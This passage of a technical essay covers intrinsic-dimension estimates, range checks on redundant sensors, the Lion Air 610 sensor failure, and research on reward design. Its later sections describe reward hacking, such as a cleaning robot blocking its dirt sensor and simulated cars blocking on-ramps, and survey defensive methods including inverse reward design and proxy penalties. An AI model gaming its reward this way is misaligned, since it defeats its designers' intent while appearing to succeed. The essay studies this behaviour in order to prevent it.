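*Unsupervised detection of semantic correlations in big data* (Acevedo, Rodriguez and Laio, 2024) measures the dependence between two groups of features by adding the dimensions of the groups and subtracting the dimension of the two combined. For the two-joint arm, the joint angles have dimension 2, the hand has dimension 1 and all three features together have dimension 2. The result is 2 + 1 − 2 = 1, which corresponds to the one constraint that the scatter plots did not show.

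### Measured intrinsic dimensions

For real data nobody knows the constraints in advance, so researchers estimate the intrinsic dimension m from samples. A common method, TwoNN (Facco et al., 2017), uses only the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours. If the points are spread evenly nearby, the second neighbour is more than μ times as far away as the first with probability μ^(−m), for any μ ≥ 1. The second neighbour is therefore more than twice as far away for half of all points on a curve, a quarter on a two-dimensional surface, and about one in a thousand in ten dimensions. TwoNN finds the m that best fits the observed ratios.

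The closest evidence on sensor readings comes from simulated robots. In *Geometry of Neural Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces*, Tiwari, Gottesman and Konidaris (2025) trained controllers on four tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The features were typically joint angles, velocities and orientations, and the controllers chose the torques at the joints. They sampled states at random from test runs and used TwoNN to estimate the intrinsic dimension. On all four tasks the estimate was far below the number of features and also below 2a + 1, where a is the number of torques. For the cheetah, which has six torques, that limit is 13.

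Tiwari and colleagues also prove the limit, for an idealized controller and for states reached within a short time of a fixed start. Their 2023 paper claimed a stricter limit of a + 1 for every state the robot can reach, and its estimates were close to that limit. The narrower 2025 claim is safer, as one of their own tests suggests. The test system has three to ten features and a single control input, and a suitable input can drive it to any state. When 1,000 random controllers of the idealized type ran it, the estimated dimension of the visited states stayed at three or below. The empty part of the box is therefore physically reachable, and although these controllers never drove the system there, a fault or a different controller could.

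Robot commands also have a low intrinsic dimension. *UniVEP* (2026), a paper on robot manipulation, analysed 2,000 command sequences from 50 simulated tasks. Each sequence has 32 time steps of 14 numbers, or 448 features. The TwoNN estimator gave an average intrinsic dimension of 2.6 per task. Each task had only 40 sequences, and neighbouring time steps are probably similar, as in any finely sampled signal.

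For network activations, *Twins* (2026) reports a dimension of about 15 for the 768 features of SigLIP, a network that encodes images. Acevedo and colleagues instead kept only the sign of each activation and estimated how many independent bits would produce the same spread of differences between samples. On simulated magnetic spins, their method gave a dimension of 8,047 for a block of 10,000 bits and 804,624 for 100 independent blocks, using 2,500 samples each time. In the last layer of Pythia, a language model, the dimension per bit fell steadily as the text grew longer, so longer texts add features faster than they add independent quantities. Because signs leave out the size of an activation, this result describes which combinations of signs occur, not volumes.

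All these estimates can be badly wrong, and for high dimensions they are usually too low. In the *UniVEP* analysis, TwoNN estimated 80 dimensions for random noise that has 448. *A Novel Approach for Intrinsic Dimension Estimation* (2025) reports that four common methods gave between 31 and 40 for a 70-dimensional cube, though two others came within one dimension of the right answer. Acevedo and colleagues attribute the low estimates to too few samples, because the number needed grows exponentially with the dimension. Binnie and colleagues add that points near a boundary lack neighbours on one side, and that most of a high-dimensional cube lies near its boundary. In their tests of 13 methods, most did well up to about six dimensions and poorly beyond that. However, they often found overestimates for sets of rotation matrices.

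Noise raises the estimated dimension. *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) added noise to points on a ten-dimensional sphere, and the estimates rose with the noise for every method tested. The effect depends on how far apart neighbouring points are relative to the noise. With 20 readings on the heading ring, the nearest neighbour is typically about 0.16 away, more than the ring's thickness of 0.1, so the ring looks like a curve. With 10,000 readings it is about 0.004 away, and the ring looks like a solid two-dimensional region. More data can therefore make the estimate less useful. *Derivation of the Sample-Size Scaling of TWO-NN Intrinsic-Dimension Estimates from Molecular Dynamics* (2026) notes that the estimate approaches the number of noisy features as samples accumulate. Its test case is a molecule described by the 45 distances among ten atoms.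 These distances have a known dimension of 24, so they obey 21 constraints.

Using more distant neighbours reduces the effect of noise but lets the surface's curvature distort the dimension estimate. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) calls this the noise-curvature dilemma. Estimates also depend on the method's settings. Binnie and colleagues applied local principal component analysis with eight cut-off rules to a 12-dimensional surface in 72 features and got estimates from 11 to 23.

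Underestimating the intrinsic dimension makes a range check's box look emptier than it is, because it implies too many constraints. With many features, though, the box can still be mostly empty even if the estimate is far too low. Suppose the true dimension of the SigLIP features is 75, five times the estimate, which leaves 693 constraints. The intrinsic dimension doesn't determine their tolerances, but if the constraints are separate and each rules out only 1% of a feature's range, the data fill 0.99^693 of the box, or about 0.1%.

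## Worked example: several sensors reading one quantity

Engineers often fit several sensors to measure the same thing, so that a failure in one shows up as disagreement with the others. Each extra sensor adds a feature but no independent quantity. Unlike the robot arm's angles, these readings are visibly correlated in every pair, and we can calculate the occupied fraction exactly.

### The formula

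Suppose d sensors read one value z, which is uniform on [0,1]. Each healthy sensor reports z plus an error of at most ε in either direction. Let s = 2ε, the largest possible gap between two healthy sensors' readings.

A reading can lie anywhere from −ε to 1 + ε, so the bounding box has sides of length 1 + s and a volume of (1 + s)^d. A box fitted to real samples is slightly smaller. With 10,000 samples, evenly spread errors and ε = 0.05, each recorded limit falls about 0.004 short of the end of the range, which is small enough to ignore.

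A set of readings is possible if some z between 0 and 1 lies within ε of all of them. Such a z exists exactly when every reading is within its own range and the highest reading is at most s = 2ε above the lowest.

To find the volume of this region, start with the lowest reading, m. If m is between −ε and 1 − ε, the other d − 1 readings can lie anywhere from m to m + s, which gives them a volume of s^(d−1). The possible values of m cover a length of 1, and any of the d sensors can be the lowest, so this part of the region has volume d s^(d−1). If m is above 1 − ε, all the readings lie in the top stretch of the range, from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. They fill a small cube of volume s^d. Adding the two parts and dividing by the volume of the box gives

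occupied fraction = (s^d + d s^(d−1)) / (1 + s)^d.

With one sensor the fraction is 1, as it should be. The table shows how it falls as the number of sensors grows, for three sizes of error.

| Sensors | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.9% | 17% | 49% |
| 3 | 0.11% | 2.3% | 20% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.28% | 7.3% |
| 5 | 0.00007% | 0.032% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 4 × 10^-15 | 4 × 10^-9 | 0.009% |

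For ε = 0.05, the possible readings of ten sensors fill about 4 billionths of their box. More accurate sensors leave more of the box empty because their readings agree more closely. But even with five sensors that can be wrong by 0.2, a fifth of the whole scale, 97% of the box is empty.

The fraction falls close to exponentially as sensors are added. The formula equals (s/(1 + s))^(d−1) multiplied by (d + s)/(1 + s). At ε = 0.05, each added sensor divides the first factor by 11, while the second grows only linearly with the number of sensors. The first factor alone is the t^c rule from the previous section, with d − 1 constraints and a tolerance of s/(1 + s). For five sensors, that rule gives a fraction 4.6 times too small, because a second sensor can read up to s above or below the first, and the rule counts only one interval of width s.

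The ellipsoid formula is less accurate here. If the sensors' errors are evenly spread, any two sensors have a correlation of 0.99, and the formula gives 0.0036% for five sensors, about a ninth of the true figure.

Suppose ten sensors form five pairs, and each pair reads a different, independent quantity. Each pair fills 17.4% of its square, so together they fill 0.174^5 of the box, or 0.016%. That is about 40,000 times the fraction for ten sensors that all read one quantity, although both cases have ten equally accurate sensors.

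### A sensor stuck inside its range

Five sensors with ε = 0.05 measure a quantity whose true value is 0.9. Four of them read 0.88, 0.93, 0.91 and 0.86. The fifth has failed and always reads 0.2. Each sensor's range check accepts values from −0.05 to 1.05, so all five readings pass.

A controller that averages the sensors gets 0.756, which is off by 0.14, nearly three times the largest error a healthy sensor can make. The median would be 0.88.

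A range check never catches a sensor stuck at a value inside its range, however long it stays stuck. A sensor stuck at 0.2, for example, always passes, because 0.2 is a valid reading when the true value is near 0.2. The only evidence of the fault is the stuck sensor's disagreement with the other four. If the true value is spread evenly over its scale and the errors are also evenly spread, a rule that no two readings may differ by more than 0.1 rejects 86% of the sets of readings that include the stuck sensor. The other 14% pass when the true value is within 0.15 of 0.2, so the stuck sensor is then not far wrong.

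### What tighter regions recover

For five sensors, the range check accepts a box with a volume of 1.61, while the data's region has a volume of 0.00051. The box is about 3,200 times too large.

Pairwise limits are the most direct check. Five sensors form ten pairs, and the engineer records the largest gap seen in each. Combined with the ranges, these ten limits reproduce the support exactly, because the derivation above used nothing else. If all the sensors have the same tolerance, the engineer can replace the ten limits with a single test that the highest reading minus the lowest does not exceed 0.1. Separate limits still help find the fault. With the stuck sensor, four of the ten gaps are too large, and that sensor is the only one involved in all four.

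The number of gap limits grows roughly with the square of the number of features. A hundred features have 4,950 pairs, so the engineer stores 5,150 limits instead of 200. The false-alarm guarantee also weakens, because each gap limit is another limit that a new sample can exceed. With 10,000 training samples, the bound on the false-alarm rate rises from 0.1% to 0.2% for five sensors, which hardly matters, but from 2% to 51% for a hundred features. An engineer who knows which sensors belong together can avoid most of this by testing only those pairs.

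A rotated box has sides along the data's principal axes, the perpendicular directions in which the data vary most, then next most, and so on. For redundant sensors, the first axis is the diagonal, along which all readings rise together, and the data extend √5 × 1.1, or 2.46, in that direction. The other four axes measure disagreement between sensors. Each axis is a list of five weights whose squares add up to 1, and the data's width along a disagreement axis is s times the sum of the weights' absolute values. That sum can't exceed √5, so the width is at most 0.224. The box's volume is therefore at most 2.46 × 0.224^4, or 0.0062, about 12 times the volume of the region the data occupy.

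How much of the factor of 12 remains depends on chance. The data vary equally along every direction in which the sensors disagree, so random variation in the sample determines which four axes the calculation returns. A typical set of axes gives a box about 6 times too large. A person can do better by choosing axes that compare sensor 1 with sensor 2, sensor 3 with sensor 4, the first pair with the second, and the fifth sensor with the other four. These axes are also perpendicular, and they give a box only 3.5 times too large.

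Rotation needs 25 weights as well as ten limits, and 25 multiplications per query. It also makes rejections harder to explain, since the operator learns only that some weighted sum of all five readings was too high. If the engineer computes the axes from the same samples as the limits, the simple false-alarm count no longer applies, because removing one sample also changes the axes. Using separate samples for the axes solves this.

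The third approach keeps the original features but uses several boxes, one for each of ten steps of 0.1 in z. While z is within one step, every reading lies in an interval of width 0.2, so the data for that step fit in a box with a volume of 0.2^5. The ten boxes have a total volume of 0.0032, about 6 times too large, and allowing for overlap barely changes this. More boxes follow the diagonal more closely, and the region covered by 40 boxes is only 1.6 times too large.

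In this example, the engineer knew the tolerance and placed the boxes by hand. Monitors for neural networks often have to find the boxes by clustering the training data. If a fixed rule assigns samples to boxes and the samples in each box set its limits, each box has its own ten extremes, so with 40 boxes and 10,000 samples the false-alarm bound rises to 4%.

| Test for five sensors, ε = 0.05 | Volume relative to the data's region | Stored numbers | Largest gap between two sensors that can pass |
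|---|---|---|---|
| Five ranges | 3,200 | 10 | 1.1 |
| Ranges and ten pairwise limits | 1 | 20 | 0.1 |
| Box along principal axes | at most 12 | 35 | at most 0.31 |
| Ten boxes along the diagonal | 6 | 100 | 0.2 |

All three tighter regions reject the stuck sensor, whose reading is at least 0.66 away from the others, but they differ on smaller faults. A sensor that reads 0.15 too high could pass the ten boxes or the rotated box, while pairwise limits would usually reject it.

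### Where they break

Tight limits are sensitive to drift. Suppose one of the five sensors drifts with age until it reads 0.02 too high. With evenly spread errors, the pairwise limits then reject 6.6% of readings, and the range check rejects 0.2%. At a drift of 0.05, they reject 31% and about 1%. Those rejections are false alarms if the operator doesn't want to hear about an ageing sensor. Often the operator doesn't, and somebody widens the limits until the alarm stops.

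When drift affects all the sensors equally, the gaps between their readings stay the same. If heat makes all five read 0.3 too high, the readings are still inside the support unless they run off the top of the scale, so no region drawn around the training data can exclude them.

For the pairwise limits to match the support exactly, the errors must also have a hard maximum, which normally distributed errors lack. With the same standard deviation as before, 0.029, the largest gap between two sensors would be about 0.16 in 10,000 samples, instead of 0.1, and about 0.20 in a million. More data therefore loosens the limits. An engineer can avoid this by setting each limit to exclude a fixed share of the training samples and accepting that share as false alarms.

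Pairwise limits reproduce the support here only because every constraint links two features. They would not help with the robot arm, whose constraint links three.

### Lion Air flight 610

The Boeing 737 MAX has a vane on each side of its nose that measures the angle of attack, which is the angle between the fuselage and the oncoming air. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea soon after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, found that the left vane had read about 21 degrees higher than the right from the take-off run until the recording ended.

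As a sensor signal, the left reading was plausible on its own. The vane can turn 100 degrees either way, so adding 21 degrees to an ordinary angle gives a value well within its range. Computers monitor the circuits inside each vane and stop using its data if they detect a fault, but the flight recorder showed no such fault on the left side.

That monitoring had detected a fault in the previous vane, which had an intermittent break in its wiring. The aircraft's maintenance system reported "AOA signal out of range", and an engineer replaced the vane the day before the accident. The replacement was misaligned but electrically sound, so the monitoring did not detect the problem.

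A test after the accident shows how rarely a limit on one sensor catches this kind of fault. KNKT reports that investigators installed a vane with a deliberate error of about 33 degrees and moved it to three positions. At zero it read −31.9 degrees, and at the upper stop it read 67.6 instead of 100. The computer displayed a message that the sensor was invalid only at the lower stop, presumably because the error had pushed the reading past the end of its scale. A technician who compared each reading with the known position would have noticed the error at once.

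The left reading was less typical of a flight. Just after take-off, it was high enough to set off the captain's stall warning, which shakes the control column, and the shaking continued for almost the whole flight. A range check fitted only to routine flights might have rejected the reading, but one fitted to data that included approaches to a stall would probably have accepted it.

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which used the reading, needed to accept high angles because it lowers the nose when the angle of attack is too high during manual flight with the flaps up. A limit low enough to reject the false reading could also have rejected the real ones that MCAS was meant to handle. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, another 737 MAX, crashed in March 2019 after its left vane reached 74.5 degrees while the right reached 15.3. A sensible range check would have caught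 the left reading, because no airliner climbs at 74.5 degrees.

MCAS took its angle of attack from one vane, which on the Lion Air flight was the left. After the pilots retracted the flaps for the last time, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the recorder shows at least 26 automatic nose-down commands. The vane was not the sole cause, since the final report lists nine contributing factors, according to Molloy (2019) in *Lion Air Flight 610*.

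The aircraft's design already included a pairwise check, an alert that was supposed to appear when the two vanes differed by 10 degrees or more for 10 seconds. But the software activated it only for airlines that had bought an optional angle-of-attack display. About 20% had, and Lion Air had not. According to KNKT, Boeing regarded the alert as supplementary information, not as a safety feature. The crew of the aircraft's previous flight had faced the same 21-degree error. Their captain compared the instruments on the two sides and concluded that his own were wrong. The crew later switched off the electric trim that MCAS was using and landed safely.

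According to FAA (2022), the American regulator's review, Boeing changed the software after the accidents so that MCAS no longer uses the two vanes' angle-of-attack readings when they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. If we plot one vane's reading against the other's on a square from −100 to 100 degrees, this limit accepts only 5.4% of the area. It would reject the Lion Air readings, which were 21 degrees apart.

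With only two sensors, the software can't determine which one is wrong when they disagree, so it can't switch to the good vane. Instead, a difference of 5.5 degrees or more for a set time turns off the whole Speed Trim System, which includes MCAS, for the rest of the flight (Aviation Today, 2020). A false alarm would also turn off these functions, and genuine faults are rare. Boeing told the Indonesian investigators of 25 stall-warning activations, mostly caused by angle-of-attack failures, in 17 years and more than 240 million flight hours on the 737. That is about one per ten million hours, so even one false alarm per million hours would mean ten for every real fault. Requiring the difference to last for a set time prevents brief disagreements from triggering the shutdown.

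Adding sensors helps only if their errors are independent. Each vane contains two devices, called resolvers, that measure its angle separately. KNKT concluded that a repair shop had most likely calibrated the accident vane wrongly. Investigators showed that leaving one switch in the wrong position on the shop's test instrument could give both resolvers the same offset, and that the standard tests after a repair would not detect it. The two resolvers would have agreed perfectly, so detecting a shared offset requires an outside reference. The revised repair manual includes a final independent check for bias, and the FAA required airlines to set every vane to known angles in a fixture and verify its readings before the aircraft flew passengers again.

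## Worked example: a designed reward over correlated features

A faulty sensor produces an unfamiliar combination of readings by accident, but an agent trained to maximize a reward searches for whatever combination scores highest. If that combination lies in the empty part of the box, a range check will not stop the agent from reaching it.

Suppose a designer rewards a cleaning robot for the dirt it collects minus the energy it uses. In training, a bigger mess yields more dirt and takes more energy to clean up, so both features follow the size of the mess, z. The value of z is uniform between 0 and 1, and each feature stays within 0.05 of it. Subtracting one feature from the other cancels z and leaves only the two small errors, so the reward in training never exceeds 0.1.

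Each feature ranges from −0.05 to 1.05, and the values below zero come from calibration error. The range check therefore accepts the corner of the box where dirt is 1.05 and energy is −0.05. The reward there is 1.1, eleven times the training maximum. The training data fill 17% of the box, as with two sensors that read one quantity. In another 41% of the box, the reward is higher than in any training state.

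The robot could get close to that corner by parking with a carpet thread across its dirt sensor, which would then count dirt all day while the wheels stand still. But cleaning up a heap of spilled flour also gives high dirt and low energy, because flour is quick to pick up, and the designer wants the robot to do that. The region is empty because nobody has checked the reward there, and the behavior in it can be good or bad.

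### Why the maximum is at a corner

A linear reward is a weighted sum of the features. Inside the box, each feature can take any value in its range regardless of the others, so the sum is largest when every term is largest. A term with a positive weight is largest at its feature's upper limit, and a term with a negative weight at the lower limit. A feature with zero weight does not affect the reward, so we can put it at either limit. The resulting point is a corner of the box, and the signs of the weights determine which one.

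If all d features rise and fall with one common quantity, only 2 of the 2^d corners of the box the range checks accept lie near the data, the one where every feature is low and the one where every feature is high. With ten features, that is 2 of 1,024. A reward with both positive and negative weights reaches its maximum within the box at one of the other 1,022.

We can also calculate how much reward the empty corner adds. Let P be the sum of the positive weights and N the sum of the negative ones with their signs dropped. If every feature is within ε of z, then

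- the largest reward on the support is max(P − N, 0) + ε(P + N), and
- the largest reward in the box is P + ε(P + N).

The difference between the two maxima is the smaller of P and N. For the cleaning robot, P and N are both 1, so the maxima are 0.1 and 1.1. With ten features, five weighted 1 and five weighted −1, they are 0.5 and 5.5. A lighter penalty reduces the difference. If the designer gives energy a weight of −0.1, the box raises the maximum only from 0.955 to 1.055.

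When all the features rise together and all the weights have the same sign, either P or N is zero and the box adds nothing, because the training data reach the best corner. But if the designer replaces energy used with battery charge remaining and gives both dirt and charge positive weights, the reward still peaks in the same empty corner, because charge falls as the mess grows.

A weight of zero is also a problem. If the designer rewards only dirt, every point with dirt at 1.05 ties for the maximum, whatever its energy, and the training data cover only 9% of those points. If the features have several separate causes, the signs need to agree only within each group, so ten features in five independent pairs have 32 corners near the data.

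With normally distributed features, we can instead compare the ellipsoid from earlier with its box. If two features have equal standard deviations, a correlation of 0.9, and reward weights of 1 and −1, the maximum reward in the box is 4.5 times as far above the mean reward as the maximum in the ellipsoid. With weights of 1 and 1, it is only 1.03 times as far.

An engineer could add the reward itself as an extra feature, as with the radius of the heading ring. For the cleaning robot, the reward ranges from −0.1 to 0.1 in training. With this feature added, the range check accepts exactly the support, but only if the weights are right.

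### What training cannot show about the weights

Designers often adjust the weights until the agent behaves well in training. Suppose two features are equal in every training state. The weights (2, −1), (0, 1) and (5, −4) then all give the same reward in any given training state, because only the sum of the weights matters there, and each pair sums to 1. At (1, 0), where the features differ, they give rewards of 2, 0 and 5.

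More training data of the same kind can't separate these rewards. Their weights differ by multiples of (1, −1), which changes the reward only when the features differ. Limiting the reward to its training range doesn't help either. With weights (2, −1), the point (0.5, 0) scores 1, which is an ordinary training value. If the designer's true weights are (0, 1), the same point is worth 0.

Each independent linear constraint on the features leaves one direction untested, so ten features that all vary linearly with one quantity leave nine. Curved constraints can leave none. For example, the cosine and sine of a compass heading fill only 14% of their box, but no weighted sum of the two is constant across all headings, so training on all headings determines both weights. This helps only if the true reward is linear in the features.

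If the features agree only approximately, training tests the difference between them, but weakly. Suppose somebody scores a sample of the cleaning robot's training states, with independent errors, and fits a linear reward by least squares. The variance of the fitted reward at (1, 0) is about 200 times the average variance over the training states, so estimating that reward as precisely as a typical training reward would take about 200 times as many scores.

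Testing on held-out data from the same source doesn't reveal the problem. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) studied reward models trained on comparisons between pairs of behaviours. On three tasks, the models classified held-out comparisons accurately at every dataset size, but agents trained with these models scored far lower on the true reward than agents trained on it directly. In additional tests, though, only the smallest dataset led to a clearly wrong reward.

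Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, use the term "feasible set" for all the rewards that fit the available feedback equally well. They write that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward from this set and treat it as the true one. They propose choosing the estimate whose largest possible error over the set is smallest. Suppose the feasible set runs from weights (0, 1) to (5, −4), and we ask how much better state (1, 0) is than state (0, 0). The true answer could be anything from 0 to 5, so the safest estimate is 2.5, which may be wrong by up to 2.5. A comparison between two training states is exact, because all the rewards in the set agree on it.

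### Inverse Reward Design

An influential early response was to treat the designed reward as evidence of what the designer wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) argues that a designer chooses a reward with particular training environments in mind, so it indicates what the designer wants in those environments but little about what they want in others. The paper assumes that a designer is more likely to choose a reward if an agent that optimizes it in training scores well on the true reward.

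The method first plans in the training environment with the designed weights w̃ and records φ̃, the average feature totals of the resulting behaviour. If the true weights are w, the probability that the designer chooses w̃ is proportional to exp(β w·φ̃), where β is the designer's assumed skill. Bayes' rule then gives

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

P(w) is the prior, and Z(w) sums the exponential term over every reward the designer could have chosen. Computing Z(w) exactly is infeasible because each alternative reward requires its own planning run. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it in two ways. The first samples a limited number of alternative rewards. The second replaces Z(w) with an integral over possible trajectories, which amounts to inferring the reward as if the designer had given β demonstrations with feature totals φ̃.

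If two features are always equal in training, their totals are equal too, and both the exponential and Z(w) depend on the two weights only through their sum. The calculation therefore narrows down the sum but leaves the split between the weights as uncertain as it was in the prior.

The robot then samples weights from the posterior distribution and picks the trajectory with the highest worst-case reward across the samples. Suppose the prior allows each weight to be between −5 and 5, and the robot has learned in training that the two weights add up to 1. The reward at (1, 0) equals the first weight, which could be as low as −4, whereas the reward at the familiar state (1, 1) is 1 under every candidate. The robot therefore chooses (1, 1). Maximizing the average reward would not give this protection, because the average of many sets of weights is another set of weights.

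Worst-case planning needs a reference point because adding a constant to every value of a feature doesn't change the posterior but can change which trajectory has the best worst case. The average features of training behaviour worked best of the reference points that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried. They also found it safer to take the worst case separately at each time step. A single set of weights for the whole trajectory would have to penalize every kind of dangerous terrain at once, and a limited sample may not contain such a set.

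### New features and new combinations

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a grid where a robot travels to a target over grass and dirt. The training map has no lava. Lava covers 5% of the test map, and they measured how often the robot crossed it.

In one test, the robot had a lava indicator that was zero throughout training. The designer's reward could give this feature any weight without affecting training behaviour. A range check catches this case because the recorded range is 0 to 0, and the first lava cell falls outside it.

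In another test, two sensors each reported three indicators, for grass, dirt and target, and in training the sensors always agreed. On the test map, one sensor reported lava as grass and the other reported it as a target. This combination was new, but every indicator had been both 0 and 1 in training, so a range check would accept the lava cell. The box of accepted values has 64 corners, and the training data reach three of them.

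A robot using inverse reward design with worst-case planning crossed lava less often in both tests than a robot that took the designed reward literally. In the second test, the robot using inverse reward design headed for a target that both sensors detected.

New combinations also cause trouble when no sensor is faulty. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes the video game CoinRun, where the coin is always on the right during training and agents can confuse running right with getting the coin. The agents have seen the left side of a level and have seen coins, but never a coin on the left. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compared several ways of training agents on similar games. Nearly all of them produced high scores on levels where the intended goal and the substitute goal coincide, so those scores could not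 show which goal an agent had learned.

A harder version of Lavaland replaced each cell's terrain indicators with 50 numbers drawn from a normal distribution that depended on the terrain. The designer fitted a linear reward to 1,000 samples of the three known terrains, with +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The method avoided lava about as well as in the simple tests. All the methods did much worse when the designer first trained a classifier to assign each cell to a known terrain and based the reward on its output. The classifier had a good chance of mistaking at least one lava cell for a target, and no check on its output can distinguish that cell from a real target.

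| What is new | Lavaland example | Range check | A check that could catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A value of one feature | Lava indicator, always 0 in training | Rejects | The range check itself |
| A combination of familiar values | Grass to one sensor, target to the other | Accepts | A test that the sensors agree |
| Neither, because the features hide the difference | Lava that the classifier labels as a target | Accepts | Only one that uses other measurements |

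Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that plans for the worst case also avoids good surprises, such as an unexpected pot of gold. It would avoid the cleaning robot's heap of flour too. The method also needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward. If the features were the red, green and blue values of each cell, for example, probably no linear reward would rank the terrains correctly.

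### Collecting the missing evidence

Designers can also settle the untested weights by using more environments. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has the designer write a separate reward for each of several environments and treats them all as evidence about one intended reward. If two features are equal in the first environment, a second can be enough to settle their weights. On thick carpet, for example, cleaning might take twice as much energy for the same dirt, so the features would be z and 2z. The weights (2, −1), (0, 1) and (5, −4) would then give rewards of 0, 2z and −3z, and the designer would notice the difference.

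In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) ask the designer to compare reward functions, choosing each question for the information it should yield. They report that this method substantially outperforms inverse reward design in test environments.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, look for features that a person has neglected when demonstrating a task. If the person controls a feature carefully, such as the tilt of a coffee cup, its value varies little between demonstrations. If a feature varies widely, either the person doesn't care about it or the demonstrations neglected it. The method compares each feature's variance with simulated reference values, then tells the person which features are in doubt and requests new demonstrations. In a simulated task and a study with a real robot arm, the method recovered the intended reward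 better than random requests did.

This test treats each feature separately, as a range check does. The cleaning robot's dirt and energy vary by the same amount, so their variances can't show that only the difference between them is untested.

A follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), replaces the extra demonstrations with choices between two trajectories. The method keeps the estimated weights of well-demonstrated features, discards the estimates for neglected ones, and sets the weights of irrelevant features close to zero. The robot then asks the question expected to reduce its uncertainty most. In simulation, this beat the standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot asked few questions.

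The robot can also tell the person to focus on the neglected features, and the calculation then assumes the answer depends only on those features. In the user study, these explanations also improved the learned reward. But if the method has classed both dirt and energy as well demonstrated, these answers can't change the split between their weights.

### Correlated proxies

Asking questions takes people's time, and the designer may not be available. An alternative is to keep the agent close to behaviour for which the reward is known to work. An agent is reward hacking when it does well by the reward it was given, the proxy, but badly by the reward its designer intended. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines this relative to a base policy, an ordinary way of behaving such as typical human driving.

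A reward counts as a proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. The two rewards can differ by any amount on states and actions that the base policy never visits.

Suppose the cleaning robot's designer wants to maximize the weight of dirt in the bin but rewards the dirt sensor's count. In training, both follow z to within 0.05, and their correlation is 0.99. If the robot parks with a thread across the sensor, it earns a proxy reward of about 1 and a true reward of about 0, while the base policy averages 0.5 on both. So a correlation of 0.99 in training doesn't prevent reward hacking.

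Laidlaw and colleagues prove a guarantee for policies that visit only states and actions the base policy also visits:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)).

Each gain is the improvement over the base policy, in standard deviations of that reward. The term χ² measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. It equals the ratio of how often the new policy visits a state to how often the base policy does, averaged over the new policy's visits, minus 1.

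If the cleaning robot starts choosing larger messes, so that z is always above 0.5, it visits those states twice as often as before and χ² is 1. The proxy reward rises by 0.25, and the formula guarantees a rise of at least 0.21 in the true reward. If the robot instead parks with a blocked sensor, the guarantee doesn't apply, because the base policy never did that.

Laidlaw and colleagues turned the formula into a training method that subtracts a penalty based on χ² from the proxy reward. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs in each of five environments. Higher is better.

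| Environment | Base policy | Proxy without penalty | Proxy with χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model responses | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not run |
| Watering tomatoes on a grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

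Optimizing the proxy without a penalty was worse than the base policy every time. In the traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed, and the self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramps. Traffic on the highway sped up while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. With the penalty, every result beat the base policy, but in the pandemic simulation the improvement was only about a tenth of that from training on the true reward. These results somewhat overstate how well the penalty works, because they use the best penalty strength for each environment, and finding it required the true reward.

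Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the policy against the worst reward that has the required correlation with the proxy. They note that the correlation places no limit on the reward in states the base policy never visits, so the worst-case reward there can be arbitrarily low. In principle, this should keep any policy away from such states, but they found that policies trained with the earlier method still visited some of them. That method uses a neural network to estimate how unfamiliar each state is, and the network had been trained too little. More training greatly reduced the visits.

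They also offer a version for rewards that are linear in known features, which assumes that no weight is negative. This assumption limits the damage from untested weights. If two features are equal in training and their weights add up to 1, the reward at (1, 0) must be between 0 and 1, whereas without the assumption it could be anything. The version lost its advantage when the true reward depended on features missing from its list.

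*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking and proves that its repaired rewards are not hackable in that sense. This guarantees only that the best policy for the repaired reward does no worse than the reference policy.

Staying close to a base policy also holds back real improvements, such as collecting the flour. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes a method meant to avoid this by judging each new experience by its effect on later behaviour. The method forecasts short training runs with and without the experience, scores both using the agent's current estimate of long-term reward, and discards the experience if including it lowers the score. In four grid games and three simulated robot tasks, agents trained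 this way did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. When the researchers changed one game so that pressing a bonus button no longer interfered with the task, the method accepted the bonus.

The method needs a starting dataset without reward hacking. To save computation, it runs the forecasts only when a reward differs noticeably from what the agent's reward model predicts. Opryshko and colleagues report that this shortcut didn't change their conclusions, but in several of their tasks the hack adds a bonus unrelated to anything in the starting data, so the prediction is bound to be wrong. The cleaning robot is a harder case because a reward model that had learned the robot's reward formula, dirt minus energy, would correctly predict a reward of 1.1 at the empty corner, and the method would accept the experience without running a forecast.

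## Experiments: what happens to points placed in the empty region

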